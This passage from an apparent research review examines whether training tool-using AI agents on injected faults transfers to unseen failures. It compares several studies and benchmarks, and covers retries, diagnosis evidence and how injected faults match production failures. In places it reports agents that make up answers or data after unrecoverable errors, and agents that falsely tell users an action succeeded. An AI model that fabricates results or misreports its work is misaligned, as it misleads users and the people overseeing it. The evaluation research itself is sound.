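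This gain is smaller than the one for execution errors but in one way more convincing. The untrained model scored 16.2% on misleading metadata and the control 18.8%, so clean training had helped a little, and the further 4.2 points can't be recovered performance that clean training had destroyed. The two fault-trained models also had equal amounts of data and training, which makes the comparison between them unusually fair.

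Some of the test cases have debatable answers, however. In one, the model must find the capital of Brazil and is given a tool called "country_info.capital". The fault adds a second tool with the abbreviated name "cou_info.cap", and only that one counts as correct, so a model that picks the obvious tool gets no credit. Two of the six metadata types work this way, and they account for about 40% of the cases. Even the model trained on the full set of faulty examples scored 12% and 14% on these two types.

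A model can learn to prefer abbreviated names by practicing on such cases, but it is unlikely to learn this from misspelled requests. To the extent that direct training taught this convention, the ratio of 0.37 understates how much of the more useful part of the skill transferred.

### PALADIN and its dictionary of remedies

Vuddanti and colleagues make the broader claim that their agents recover from failures they have never seen. PALADIN combines the fine-tuned model described earlier with a dictionary of more than 55 example failures, each with a remedy. When a call fails, the software finds the most similar failure in the dictionary, and the agent carries out the listed remedy.

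The generalization test combined unused prompts from ToolBench, a public collection of tool-use tasks, with injected errors that are not in the dictionary. These errors may well belong to classes the agent practiced on, since the dictionary and the training data both cover all seven classes of error in ToolScan, an existing classification of tool-use mistakes. The dictionary also returns its closest match for any error, so if an unlisted server error needs the same remedy as a listed one, the agent will look as if it had generalized.

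The results don't settle whether training on some faults helps with withheld types, because the figures presented as generalization are nearly identical to those for the main test. The generalization figures cover recovery, task success and the avoidance of falsely claimed successes for four models, and eleven of the twelve percentages match the main results after rounding. The exception is Gemma-3-12B's task success, which is 87.4% in one place and 78.38% in the other. Two separate test sets are unlikely to agree this closely by chance. The appendix has a chart for unseen errors, but the text gives no separate numbers for them.

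The abstract also states that PALADIN retains 95.2% of its recovery performance on unseen tools. That figure covers familiar kinds of error in unfamiliar tools. The appendix says that the test used the same simulator and error classification, and that most of the remaining failures involved authentication or results spread over several pages.

A more informative experiment tested the trained model without the dictionary. The table compares its recovery rates with those of the untrained models and of agents trained on successful ToolBench trajectories, which are the closest thing to a clean-trained control.

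| Model | Untrained | Trained on successes | PALADIN | PALADIN without dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 32.8% | 89.7% | 61.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7% | 33.5% | 94.7% | 73.3% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 51.4% | 96.1% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 49.2% | 79.8% | 48.6% |

For three of the models, training alone seems to add roughly 30 to 40 points compared with the agents trained on successes. Llama-3.1-8B loses its whole advantage when the dictionary is removed. The comparison is rough, since the two kinds of training data differ in more than the presence of faults. It's also unclear which errors the last column covers, because the appendix labels this experiment's chart as a test on unseen errors, but the starting figures are again the same as in the main test.

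Agents with access to remedies can recover from many failures without PALADIN's training. Vuddanti and colleagues built a comparison agent in which a second model checks each call and, when it finds an error, sends the agent to a list of prescribed remedies. The agent could consult the list with a probability of 70%. With Gemma-3-12B, it recovered from 76.3% of failures, more than the trained Gemma model did without its dictionary. Measuring how fault training affects recovery from unfamiliar failures would require testing the trained model alone, on errors whose remedies appear in neither the training data nor the dictionary.

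When Vuddanti and colleagues trained agents on injected failures without the written recoveries, the agents settled on retrying once and often failed to switch tools or change their plan. The paper gives no figures for this, but Zhou and colleagues' execution test rewards the same habit.

GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results against guidelines that list the expected remedies. Some of the measured recovery may therefore only show that the agent responds to faults as GPT-5 would.

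### When the test faults resemble the training faults

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) study a setting they call OpenAgent, in which requests, tools and tool feedback change after training. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, by supervised fine-tuning and another by reinforcement learning, both at first without faults. The tasks were simple map lookups and calculations, with 6,050 samples for training and 880 for testing.

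The two versions failed in different ways. When a tool returned a notice that it was obsolete and named a replacement, the supervised model often carried on as if the call had worked, while the reinforcement-learning model usually switched to the replacement. When a necessary tool had failed for good, the supervised model ignored the error and gave an unsupported answer. The reinforcement-learning model acknowledged the failure but still made up an answer. Lv and colleagues suspect it did this because its rewards were designed as if every task had a solution.

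To repair the supervised model, they replaced 30% of its examples with faulty ones of three kinds. The first contains unexpected feedback followed by a correction, the second contains a fatal error followed by a refusal, and the third renames tools and rewords their documentation. They then tested the model on four problems:

- a trap, in which a familiar tool now has a description that forbids its use
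- a redirection, in which a tool's reply says that it is obsolete and names another
- a reversed order, in which the documentation now requires the agent to call the second tool first
- a fatal error with no alternative tool, where the right response is to refuse

Two of the four test problems share a mechanism with the training faults, although the authors state that no pattern of variation from the test set appears in training and that they generated the faults automatically without knowledge of the test's variations. Their description of the training faults names "tool redirection or value deprecation" as examples of unexpected feedback, and redirection is one of the four test problems. Fatal errors without an alternative also appear in both training and test. The training and test faults may still differ in wording and in individual cases.

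Lv and colleagues also trained models with only one kind of fault at a time, which shows transfer more clearly. The first three columns show accuracy on the altered tasks minus a clean baseline, in percentage points, so higher is better. The last column shows the share of unsolvable tasks that the model refused. All models trained for 800 steps.

| Faults in training | Trap | Redirection | Reversed order | Refusals after fatal error |
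|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Unexpected feedback only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| Renamed tools only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

The near-perfect refusal rate comes almost entirely from direct practice. A model that had practiced unexpected feedback, and so had learned to read a tool's reply and act on it, refused only 1.7% of the unsolvable tasks. Its gain was 1.5 points, compared with 99 for the model that practiced fatal errors, which makes the transfer ratio about 0.02. The two faults look similar to the agent because a tool reports a problem in both cases, but the agent should try again after unexpected feedback and give up after a fatal error.

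Transfer in the opposite direction was also limited. Training on fatal errors improved the result on redirection by 8.8 points, about a fifth of the improvement from training on unexpected feedback, though this share, like the ratios calculated from robustness gaps, is less reliable. The version trained on all three kinds of fault refused nearly every unsolvable task and still came within about five points of the baseline on redirection, where refusing would count as a failure, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything.

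Training with renamed tools helped models handle a withheld fault that reverses the order in which tools have to run. It brought 17.4 of the 18.2 points gained on that fault by training on the full mixture, which also had no examples of reversed order. Lv and colleagues explain that a model which can't rely on familiar names has to read the documentation. Handling the reversed order also requires reading it.

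So transfer seems to depend more on whether the same response fixes both faults than on how similar the faults look. This also fits the results of Zhou and colleagues, whose execution errors can all be fixed by making another, correct call. The explanation is tentative because the pattern comes from only two small models and a handful of fault types.

### Familiar faults in new applications

Chen and colleagues report the broadest set of controlled results. Their method, NoisyAgent, injects faults during reinforcement learning, and they compared it with the same learning algorithm without injected faults. They trained models of 8 and 32 billion parameters in synthetic environments, then tested them on customer service tasks in retail, airlines and telecoms, and on tasks in food delivery, in-store services and travel.

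Under faults, the fault-trained model outscored the control in all six domains at both sizes, by 1.25 to 7 points. Its average lead was 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger. It also led on clean tasks, by averages of 1.3 and 1.8 points. These clean-task leads are over a third as large as the leads under faults, which suggests that training with faults improved general competence as well as the handling of faults.

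These gains provide little evidence about withheld fault types because the test, AgentNoiseBench, contains nearly the same tool faults as the training. The experiment does support transfer to new tasks and applications, more consistently than any other study here.

Fault training may not always work by making agents more persistent. On faulty retail tasks, the fault-trained 8-billion-parameter model made 11.4 tool calls per task, compared with 13.7 for the control, and wrote about twice as much text. On clean tasks, the two made similar numbers of calls. Zhou and colleagues' model improved by calling tools when the control gave up, but this one improved while making fewer calls. The difference may come from the type of fault, since a second call gets past a brief timeout but may not help when results are misleading or padded.

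The amount of fault training also mattered a great deal. Chen and colleagues varied it for the 8-billion-parameter model on food delivery:

| Training | Success with faults | Success without faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| No faults | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Faults in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Faults in some attempts, fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| Faults in some attempts, rising difficulty | 21.50% | 22.25% |

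Training with faults in every attempt improved the model only slightly, even on clean tasks. Under faults, it did worse than a model that had never practiced them. Mixing clean and faulty attempts produced most of the improvement, and gradually raising the difficulty added a little more.

Zhou and colleagues saw no such harm, although every one of their training examples contained a fault. Their tasks took a single step and the program scored each answer immediately, so the model still got feedback on which answers were good. Chen and colleagues used longer tasks where the reward arrives only at the end, so a model that almost always fails gets little indication of what it should have done. This is probably why the same proportion of faults ruined training only on the longer tasks. A failure to transfer may therefore reflect poorly chosen training conditions rather than a skill that can't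 transfer.

The table sets out which faults the models practiced, what was new to them in the test, and how much they gained.

| Study and test | Faults in training | What was new in the test | Gain over a model trained without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, execution errors | Altered text, extra tools, misleading metadata | The whole family | 8.9 points (4.1 over the untrained model) |
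| Zhou and colleagues, misleading metadata | Altered text, extra tools | The whole family | 4.2 points, against 11.5 with direct practice |
| Vuddanti and colleagues, unlisted errors | All seven ToolScan classes | Individual errors, possibly from practiced classes | No separate figures in the text |
| Lv and colleagues, redirection and fatal errors | Unexpected feedback, fatal errors, renamed tools | Cases and perhaps wording | 40 points on redirection, 99 on refusals |
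| Lv and colleagues, fatal errors | Unexpected feedback only | The type and the required response | 1.5 points on refusals |
| Lv and colleagues, reversed order | Renamed tools only | The type | 17.4 points |
| Chen and colleagues, AgentNoiseBench | Difficult users and four kinds of tool fault | Tasks and applications, with the same kinds of tool fault | 3.8 points (8 billion parameters), 4.7 points (32 billion) |

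## How can general recovery skill be told from memorized fault patterns?

A booking agent trained on timeouts might handle rate limits better than its control for several reasons. It may have learned a leaked pattern, such as a field name that appears in both the training errors and the test errors. It may have learned a single habit, such as repeating any failed call, that also works for rate limits. It may have become better at using tools in general, with or without faults. Or it may have learned to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and choose a response that fits. This last skill would be the best reason to expect the agent to handle failures nobody thought to inject.

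These explanations predict different results when the tester changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the test | Leaked pattern | One habit | General ability | Detection and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the error, keep its meaning | Gain disappears | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain stays |
| Keep the wording, change the right response | Old response | Old response | Gain similar to that on clean tasks | New response |
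| Make the fault permanent | Old response | Endless retries | Gain similar to that on clean tasks | Agent switches tools or stops |
| Remove the fault | No gain | Needless retries or checks | Gain stays | Few false alarms |
| Remove any recovery dictionary | Gain disappears if the dictionary was the leak | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain stays |

A model may show a mixture of these. General ability is the easiest part to estimate because it should also raise scores on clean tasks. Subtracting the gain on clean tasks from the gain under faults gives a rough estimate of the fault-specific gain. For Chen and colleagues' models, this is 2.5 of the 3.8 points gained under faults at 8 billion parameters, and 2.9 of 4.7 at 32 billion. For Zhou and colleagues' execution errors, it is 8.4 of 8.9 points, so general ability explains very little of that gain. The subtraction assumes that general ability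 adds the same number of points to clean and faulty tasks, which may not be true.

### An agent that always retries

In this invented example, fault training has taught the booking agent only to repeat a failed call until it works or the agent runs out of steps. The agent and its control both complete 80% of tasks when nothing fails. After a failed search, the control keeps retrying in 40% of tasks, tells the user about the problem in 30% and makes up a fare in 30%.

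| Test | Response that passes | Control | Fault-trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit that clears after one call (withheld type) | Repeat the search | 32% | 80% |
| Rate limit that never clears | Tell the user | 30% | 0% |
| No fault | Finish the booking | 80% | 80% |

If an agent trained directly on rate limits also reaches 80%, the transfer ratio is (80 − 32) / (80 − 32) = 1, so the withheld-type test suggests perfect transfer. But the evaluated agent fails every task in the permanent-fault test, which uses the same error message.

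A fair permanent-fault test must let the agent find out that the fault is permanent. When both tests open with the same message, one or two retries are reasonable, and the test should penalize only an agent that never stops. If the message rules out a retry, as "Account Quota Exhausted" does in ToolMaze, even one retry suggests the agent hasn't understood it.

Real agents show a similar weakness. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent six tasks that needed data from a service that refused access. Running on Qwen3-8B, the agent sent an average of 7.7 requests, and in a third of the runs it wrote a result file with data it must have made up. With Qwen3-32B, it sent an average of 3.8 requests and made up data in half of the runs. When the researchers added software that recognized the refusal and told the model that retrying wouldn't help, both models sent one request and reported the problem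 in all 12 runs. The models were able to stop, but often didn't recognize that they should until they were told retrying was useless.

An agent that applies common patches out of habit can also appear skilled at repair if a test checks only the output. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) tested whether agents can trace faults in data pipelines, the chains of programs that turn raw records into reports. They also tried simple patches that involve no diagnosis, such as filling in missing values or deleting duplicate rows. In 53 tasks where the fault visibly changed the output, the best of these patches restored the correct output 51% of the time, but the patches identified the faulty object in only 6% of tasks.

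### The same error in another form

Rewording an error tests for leaked patterns, but where the error appears in the conversation matters too, and the effect can be large.

Woo and colleagues tested their six open models on 60 synthetic scenarios with errors that were temporary, fixable by changing the call, or unrecoverable. The error normally appeared in the tool's reply. In another version, the researchers removed the failed call and its reply and restated the error in a note attached to the user's request. With the note, the five models that had rarely retried after temporary errors almost always responded correctly to both temporary and fixable errors. Moving the error helped five of the six models even when the note contained no advice.

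These models could apparently identify the right response to an error but often failed to carry it out when the error arrived in a tool's reply. Fault training might fix this just by teaching a model to act on errors in tool replies, which would be useful but would not add any skill in diagnosis. One check is to give the clean-trained control its errors as notes instead of in tool replies. If its score rises to that of the fault-trained model, fault training probably brought out an ability that the control already had.

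Changing the form of an error can also make a model respond worse to it. After an unrecoverable error, Llama-3.3-70B stopped calling tools in 95% of cases when the error stayed in the tool's reply. When a note replaced the failed exchange, the model stopped in only 2%, even though the note included a warning that retrying wouldn't work. When the researchers kept the exchange and put the same note in a new user message, it stopped every time. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B stopped in 0 of 60 cases when the failed exchange was removed, even with the instruction "Do not call any tool again", but in 59 of 60 when a new user message followed the failed exchange.

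A fault-trained model and its control should therefore receive errors in the same form, and preferably in several forms, because a difference in message layout could otherwise look like a difference in skill. Better delivery of errors can also raise success as much as training does. Software that automatically added such notes raised success on ToolMaze's loud faults by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models of 32 to 70 billion, without changing the models. It had no measurable effect on Kraishan's tasks, so these gains also depend on the test.

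### When a retry does harm

Another test keeps the error message the same but changes which response is correct. For example, the same timeout message might appear after a flight search and after a booking confirmation. An agent that reacts only to the message will treat both cases alike.

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) measured the damage that repeating an action can cause. An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Xu recorded 96 model responses, then ran the proposed actions through several versions of the software that carries out an agent's tool calls. No model made decisions during the trials, so the results show the effects of repeated actions, not how often an agent would choose to repeat them.

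In one set of trials, the action succeeded but its confirmation arrived late or never. Each of three simpler versions of the software repeated the action's effect in 66 of 100 trials. The full version, which gave every action a fixed identity that the receiving system could recognize, never repeated an effect. After crashes and duplicate requests, the simpler versions repeated the effect in 117 of 200 trials, and the full version again never did.

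When confirmations were lost or late, the simpler versions duplicated every new alert and every ticket update. They never duplicated a change to a case's status, because the receiving system checked the current status and rejected the second attempt. If every tool in a test either has a safeguard like this or only reads data, an agent that always retries will look harmless. However, Xu counted operations rather than their consequences, and a repeated ticket update may leave the ticket unchanged.

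Preventing duplicate actions also doesn't show whether the original action went through. Xu kept the protection against duplicates but switched off the step that looks up the result after a failure. No action happened twice, but in all 100 trials on Linux the software couldn't determine whether the action had gone through. A booking agent in that position would avoid buying a second ticket but couldn't determine whether the user already had one.

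Tests of fault training should include tools that change data and count the resulting records. A duplicate booking should count as a failure even if the agent's final message is correct. The test should also check that the agent looked up the booking before telling the user anything.

### When nothing has gone wrong

An agent that has learned to expect faults may react to ones that aren't there. Running the same tasks without the fault shows whether it repeats calls that worked, checks results unnecessarily or reports nonexistent problems. The always-retry agent behaves normally on ordinary clean tasks because no error triggers a retry. Some clean tasks should therefore contain valid results that resemble failures, such as a search that correctly finds no flights.

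In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that lessons about a failure can do harm when that failure is absent. They worked with written advice and did not train the model. ACE, an existing method, collects lessons from earlier tasks and keeps them in the agent's prompt. In WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent with such lessons found a matching product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it. Deleting the lessons about failures raised ACE's average reward from 0.335 to 0.391. On Mind2Web Replay, a test of website navigation, it raised the share of steps completed from 56.2% to 64.3%.

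Sentry keeps its lessons outside the prompt and shows the agent a few of them only after it detects a matching failure. When Ji and colleagues also kept all the lessons permanently in the prompt, the WebShop reward fell from 0.364 to 0.296. In a separate experiment, a version of Sentry that intervened without checking whether the agent needed help scored 0.136, while an agent with no help scored 0.170.

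What a model learns from fault training is always present in its weights, so similar misfires seem possible. They aren't inevitable, since Chen and colleagues' models improved on clean tasks after fault training. But needless retries can waste time and money without lowering accuracy, so they need to be counted separately.

The same study shows how to test a system without its recovery dictionary. Ji and colleagues collected lessons on 50 tasks and tested on 50 others, keeping the rest of the system unchanged. On WebShop, the plain agent scored 0.186, Sentry without stored lessons scored 0.251, and Sentry with a fixed set of lessons scored 0.364. The lessons therefore account for nearly two thirds of the improvement on WebShop, and about half on Mind2Web Replay. As with PALADIN, a claim about what training taught the model must be based on the score without the dictionary.

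### What the agent saw before it acted

Even if an agent passes all these tests, its final answer doesn't show whether it detected the fault or happened to avoid it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by recording when evidence against a false result reached the agent. It covers 1,191 runs with faults, from five models on airline and retail tasks.

One of the injected faults makes the airline's tool report that it has changed a flight when it hasn't. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed before looking up the reservation. In another, it looks up the reservation first, sees the old flight and still makes the same false claim. The fault and the outcome are the same in both runs, but only the agent in the second run had seen evidence of the fault before making the claim.

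Agents relied on the false report in 101 of the 141 runs in the main analysis of this fault. In 57 of those they never saw the record that contradicted it, in 27 they saw it too late, and in 17 they saw it before relying on the report. The 72% failure rate is therefore mostly due to agents not looking in time. To reduce it, developers should probably start by teaching agents to check their changes, because interpreting the evidence better would help in only a few of these runs.

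A pass is just as ambiguous. The interface included a cue that encouraged agents to look up the reservation again after a change. With the cue, the contradicting record arrived in time in 54 of 115 runs, and agents relied on the false report in 76. Without it, the record never arrived in time, and agents relied on the report in all 115. The 39 passes with the cue seem to have depended on it, since the tool's reply gave no reason for suspicion.

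He and colleagues also ran a check that does point to detection. They altered the reservation record so that it agreed with the false report. Agents had relied on the report in 47 of 56 runs when the record contradicted it, and they relied on it in all 56 once the two agreed. The contradiction had therefore led agents to reject the report in the other nine runs. An agent that distrusted every result would have kept rejecting the report after the change.

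Agents can rely on false data even when they see evidence against it. One fault changed the return date in a reservation, but the same reply still contained an outbound date that contradicted it. Agents relied on the false date in all 149 runs.

The final message can also mislead about timing. In the false-success runs where the contradiction arrived late, 26 of 27 agents eventually stopped endorsing the false report. He et al. distinguish this late correction from preventing the error and from repairing its effects. For example, the correction does little for a customer who has already left for the airport.

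Automated grading of these runs is unreliable. A language model that graded them using a description of the fault concluded that the agent had relied on the fault in 16 of 20 runs where it hadn't. Studies that use such a grader need people to check a sample of both passes and failures.

### Evidence behind a correct diagnosis

DataTrace scores whether an agent gathered enough evidence for its diagnosis. In one example, a dashboard shows revenue of $124 million when the correct figure is $127 million, because a table several steps earlier contains the previous day's exchange rates. Since the researchers planted the fault, they know which object is wrong and which objects connect it to the dashboard. Their measure, evidence recall, is

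number of objects on that path that the agent inspected / number of objects on the path.

A correct diagnosis counts as supported if the agent inspected at least half of the objects on the path. In the example, the path has three objects: the exchange rates, the payments and the revenue table. An agent that inspects only one of them and names the right cause scores 1/3, so its answer counts as a lucky guess.

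Seven commercial models made 431 correct diagnoses in 896 runs, 326 for loud failures and 105 for silent faults. Of the correct diagnoses for loud failures, 75 (23%) were unsupported, while all those for silent faults were supported.

The likely reason is that error messages often reveal the fault. Renaming a database column, for example, produces an error that names the missing column. In a pilot, GPT-5 diagnosed this fault correctly every time, but 92% of its runs were lucky guesses by this measure. Two further experiments support this explanation. Hiding the detailed logs while keeping the exact symptom barely changed GPT-5's accuracy (43% and 42%). In an experiment with only 20 runs per condition, Kwok and colleagues hid the logs and also replaced the symptom with a general description. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 35% to 10%, and its lucky guesses fell from 15% of runs to none.

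An agent can reasonably read the cause off an error message, as an engineer would, but doing so is weak evidence that it could find a fault whose message doesn't name the cause. A gain on withheld loud faults is therefore weaker evidence of diagnostic skill than an equal gain on silent ones.

Inspecting an object doesn't prove that the agent used it. Kwok and colleagues tested this in a small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 55 tasks. Whenever the agent opened an object on the path, they replaced its contents with a notice that access was restricted. Only 2 of 17 correct and supported diagnoses changed, and none of the 3 lucky guesses did. The agent may have found the same information elsewhere, or it may never have needed it. Without repeated runs of the unaltered tasks, even the two changes could be chance. Evidence recall is therefore best read as a record of where the agent looked. It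 can also be too strict, because it recognizes only one path per task and an agent may have good evidence from another.

The measure can also serve as a training signal. Kwok and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct diagnoses and inspecting the path. On a matched set of about 500 runs, accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%, and the share of correct diagnoses that lacked support fell from 16.3% to 5.4%. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of good investigations instead lowered accuracy to 17.1% and raised the unsupported share to 52.1%. In another experiment, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 22.8% to 34.1%, but the unsupported share also rose, from 9.8% to 39.3%. The fine-tuned models seem to have learned the answers more readily than how to investigate.

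The reinforcement-learning model might simply have learned to open more objects, because its reward included evidence recall. But a version rewarded only for correct answers also reduced the unsupported share on renamed columns, from 62.2% to 29.2%, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. With evidence recall included in the reward, the share was 20.8%.

The improvement carried over to two pipelines that the model hadn't trained on. The unsupported share for renamed columns fell from 71.9% to 37.5% in a retail pipeline and from 76.5% to 60.8% in a warehouse pipeline, and accuracy rose to nearly 100% in both. This shows transfer to new environments, but the fault type was familiar. The baseline was also the untrained model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of practice with faults from that of extra practice with data pipelines.

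Results changed little across a wider range of faults. On the benchmark's main test, which covers nine kinds of fault, a version of the same model trained by a related method diagnosed 5 of 128 cases correctly, the same number as before training. Supported diagnoses rose from 2 to 4, which could easily be chance. The stronger Qwen3.6-27B had more room to show an effect, but its supported diagnoses rose only from 65 to 67 in 127 paired runs.

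## How closely do injected faults match failures recorded in production?

Developers can compare their injected faults directly with production failures to see how much they differ. DataTrace did this for data pipelines and found essentially no fault family common to both sets.

### How to compare the two

The comparison needs a sample of production traces, the recorded runs of a deployed agent. It should be a random sample of all runs, because incident reports leave out failures that nobody noticed. The team also has to decide what counts as one failure. If an airline's system goes down for an hour and 500 search calls time out, that is one failure if the team counts incidents, but 500 if it counts calls.

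People should then label both sets with one scheme, ideally without knowing which set a trace came from. The labels need to separate faults outside the agent from the agent's own mistakes. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) examines failures of agent systems collected from GitHub, where developers share code and report bugs. Of the 771 failures that arose while an agent was carrying out an action, 39% were mainly the agent's fault, as when an agent invents an argument for a tool call. Only the other 61% are comparable to injected tool faults, though both kinds may look like a failed tool call.

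Annotators often disagree about how to label a failure. In a pilot by Li and colleagues, their agreement was only 0.3 to 0.4 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With clearer rules, two people reached 0.65 when labeling the type of failure in 150 GitHub cases. In a study by Kaynar and colleagues, two language models reached 0.58 when sorting agents' behavior into categories, but 0.91 when they only had to compare an agent's answer with the known result. The safest labels are therefore ones that can be checked against a record, such as whether the tool returned an error code.

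Suppose the booking agent's developers end up with these shares (the numbers are invented):

| Fault type | Injected | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 60% | 25% |
| Rate limit | 30% | 15% |
| Outdated price | 10% | 40% |
| Conversation lost in a restart | 0% | 20% |

Coverage, here 80%, is the share of production failures whose type the developers also inject. It doesn't depend on how often they inject each type, so injecting one outdated price and a thousand timeouts would cover every outdated price in production.

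Total variation distance accounts for how often each fault type occurs. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two columns, which here is (35 + 15 + 30 + 20) / 2 = 50 points, or 0.5. This is the share of injected faults that would have to change type for the two columns to match. The distance ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the two sets have no type in common.

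The measured distance depends on how finely the scheme divides the faults. It also tends to be too high in small samples, since even two samples from the same source will differ a little. To see how much of the distance could be chance, the team can repeatedly pool all the cases, split them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and recalculate the distance.

Faults with the same label can differ in where they occur and how long they last. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is a common way to compare injected and production faults on a numeric property such as duration. It is the largest difference, at any duration, between the shares of injected and production faults that ended within that time. If 95% of injected timeouts end within a minute but only 30% of production timeouts do, the distance is at least 0.65.

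These measures can only find differences that somebody thought to record, but a classifier may find others. The team trains it to tell injected traces from real ones, using equal numbers of each, and tests it on incidents it hasn't seen. If it is right about half the time, it has found no usable difference. No classifier can be more accurate than (1 + D) / 2, where D is the total variation distance between the two sets, measured on the classifier's inputs. So, apart from sampling error, an accuracy of 80% implies a distance of at least 0.6.

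The classifier can reach high accuracy by using a server name or a date format, even when the faults are realistic. Running the same test on clean traces from both sources can check for this. If the classifier separates those just as well, it is probably detecting differences between the environments. Fixed error strings probably also reveal which faults were injected, and Kaynar and colleagues avoid them by making real files and databases fail. Low accuracy can also mislead, since a better classifier might find a difference that this one missed. Reading the real failures that the classifier identifies most confidently is an easy way to find out what the injector lacks.

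### Injected faults and mined incidents in DataTrace

Kwok and colleagues compared their injected pipeline faults with incidents from BIRD-CRITIC, a public collection of database problems users ran into. One comparison used three older OpenAI models, with 258 runs on injected faults and 60 on ten mined incidents. The total variation distance between the two sets was 1.0 for fault family and 0.67 for symptom type (loud or silent). The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance for the length of the evidence path was 0.63.

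The mined incidents are almost all of one kind, a database query that runs without error but doesn't answer the user's question. In one, the user wants cards that meet three of four criteria, but the query returns only cards that meet all four. The injector produces no faults of this kind, and many of the faults it does produce are loud, while the mined ones are silent. If every mined incident was silent, a distance of 0.67 means that about a third of the injected faults were too.

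The distance is 1.0 partly because of how the researchers grouped faults into families. Their injected faults include query mistakes, such as wrong join keys and missing filter conditions. A broader family covering all faulty queries would include both injected faults and production failures, which would lower the distance.

But the finer division does capture a difference in what an agent has to do. In the mined incidents, only the user's report gives what the query should have returned, so an agent has to read it, and all three models did in every run. On a set of injected faults where similar reports were available but optional, GPT-5 opened them in 3.5% of runs and the other two models never did. With injected faults, the models also tended to blame something too close to the visible symptom, but none of their 15 misplaced diagnoses on the mined incidents made that mistake.

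In a later comparison, Kwok and colleagues used 40 mined incidents and three newer models. The table covers both comparisons and shows how often each model found the root cause.

| Model | Injected faults | Mined incidents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.4% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 0.0% |

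In each comparison, the three models rank in the same order on injected and mined faults. This is weak evidence that performance on injected faults predicts performance on real ones. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated tests would agree one time in six. In the later comparison, the lower two models solved 2 of 40 and 0 of 40 mined incidents, a difference that could easily be chance. The remaining agreement, that the same model came first on both kinds of fault, would happen by chance one time in three. Strong models also tend to do better on most tests, even tests that have little in common.

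Testing whether fault training works requires comparing two versions of one model, so the size of the difference matters. GPT-5.6 Sol led DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 27 points on injected faults and by 92 on mined incidents. DeepSeek led Gemini by 22 points on injected faults but by 5 on mined incidents. If training on injected faults raised a model's score on them by 25 points, its gain on mined incidents could therefore be much larger or much smaller.

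Some of these shifts may have little to do with the faults. The injected tests in the later comparison cover the whole benchmark, including pipelines that don't come from BIRD-CRITIC. The mined incidents are also partly artificial. A user made the original mistake, but Kwok and colleagues put the faulty query in a report inside an otherwise clean data warehouse. The root cause is always that report, so an agent that always blamed the report would score 100%.

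A realistic system may matter as much as a realistic fault. The same researchers injected faults into 34 real business pipelines, which are larger than the ones they generated. GPT-5 located none of these faults and GPT-5 mini located about two. In some of the pipelines the faults had no effect, as sometimes happened with the partial-data fault in Kaynar and colleagues' runs.

Kwok and colleagues also proposed a test of transfer. They would fine-tune an open model on agents' runs with injected faults, then compare it with the same model before fine-tuning on mined incidents that neither had seen. They planned three versions of the training data: all runs, only runs with correct diagnoses, and only runs whose diagnoses had enough evidence. They had not done this training, but they had checked the data and found that 27% to 33% of the correct diagnoses lacked sufficient evidence. The test would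 also need a control model trained on runs without injected faults to show that any improvement came from the faults.

### A chosen mix and a record of silent failures

Without production logs, developers have to choose a fault mix by judgment. Rabanser and colleagues used 30% timeouts, 25% server errors, 20% rate limits and 15% network errors, so 90% of their faults are explicit errors. The rest are truncated results (5%), malformed responses (3%) and empty responses (2%). They describe all of these as common failure modes in production but cite no data for the shares.

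Few of these faults reach the agent. The injector triggers a fault on 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode it then repeats the call itself up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three attempts fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, so the agent sees a fault on only about 2.1% of its calls. It would see no faults in about 81% of ten-call tasks. Faults are drawn independently for each call, so an agent that repeats a failed call succeeds about 98% of the time.

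This probably helps explain why most of the 15 models Rabanser and colleagues tested scored near the maximum on robustness to faults. They caution that their tests cover only some of the changes agents face. They point out that reliability engineers normally start from an operational profile, the distribution of demands a system will meet. Nobody has such a profile for agents in general, because an agent may encounter any web page, tool or instruction.

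*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes failures that look nothing like this mix. Wu runs a personal-assistant agent with about 40 scheduled jobs and eight language model providers. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, the system had 22 incidents in which something was failing while every automated check looked normal.

| Mechanism | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Somebody skipped a deployment step, or a diagnostic tool was itself blocked | 8 |
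| Software swallowed an error or removed its cause | 5 |
| The code relied on a wrong assumption about its surroundings | 4 |
| The system turned bad input into a plausible but false output | 4 |
| The operating system or another platform behaved unexpectedly | 1 |

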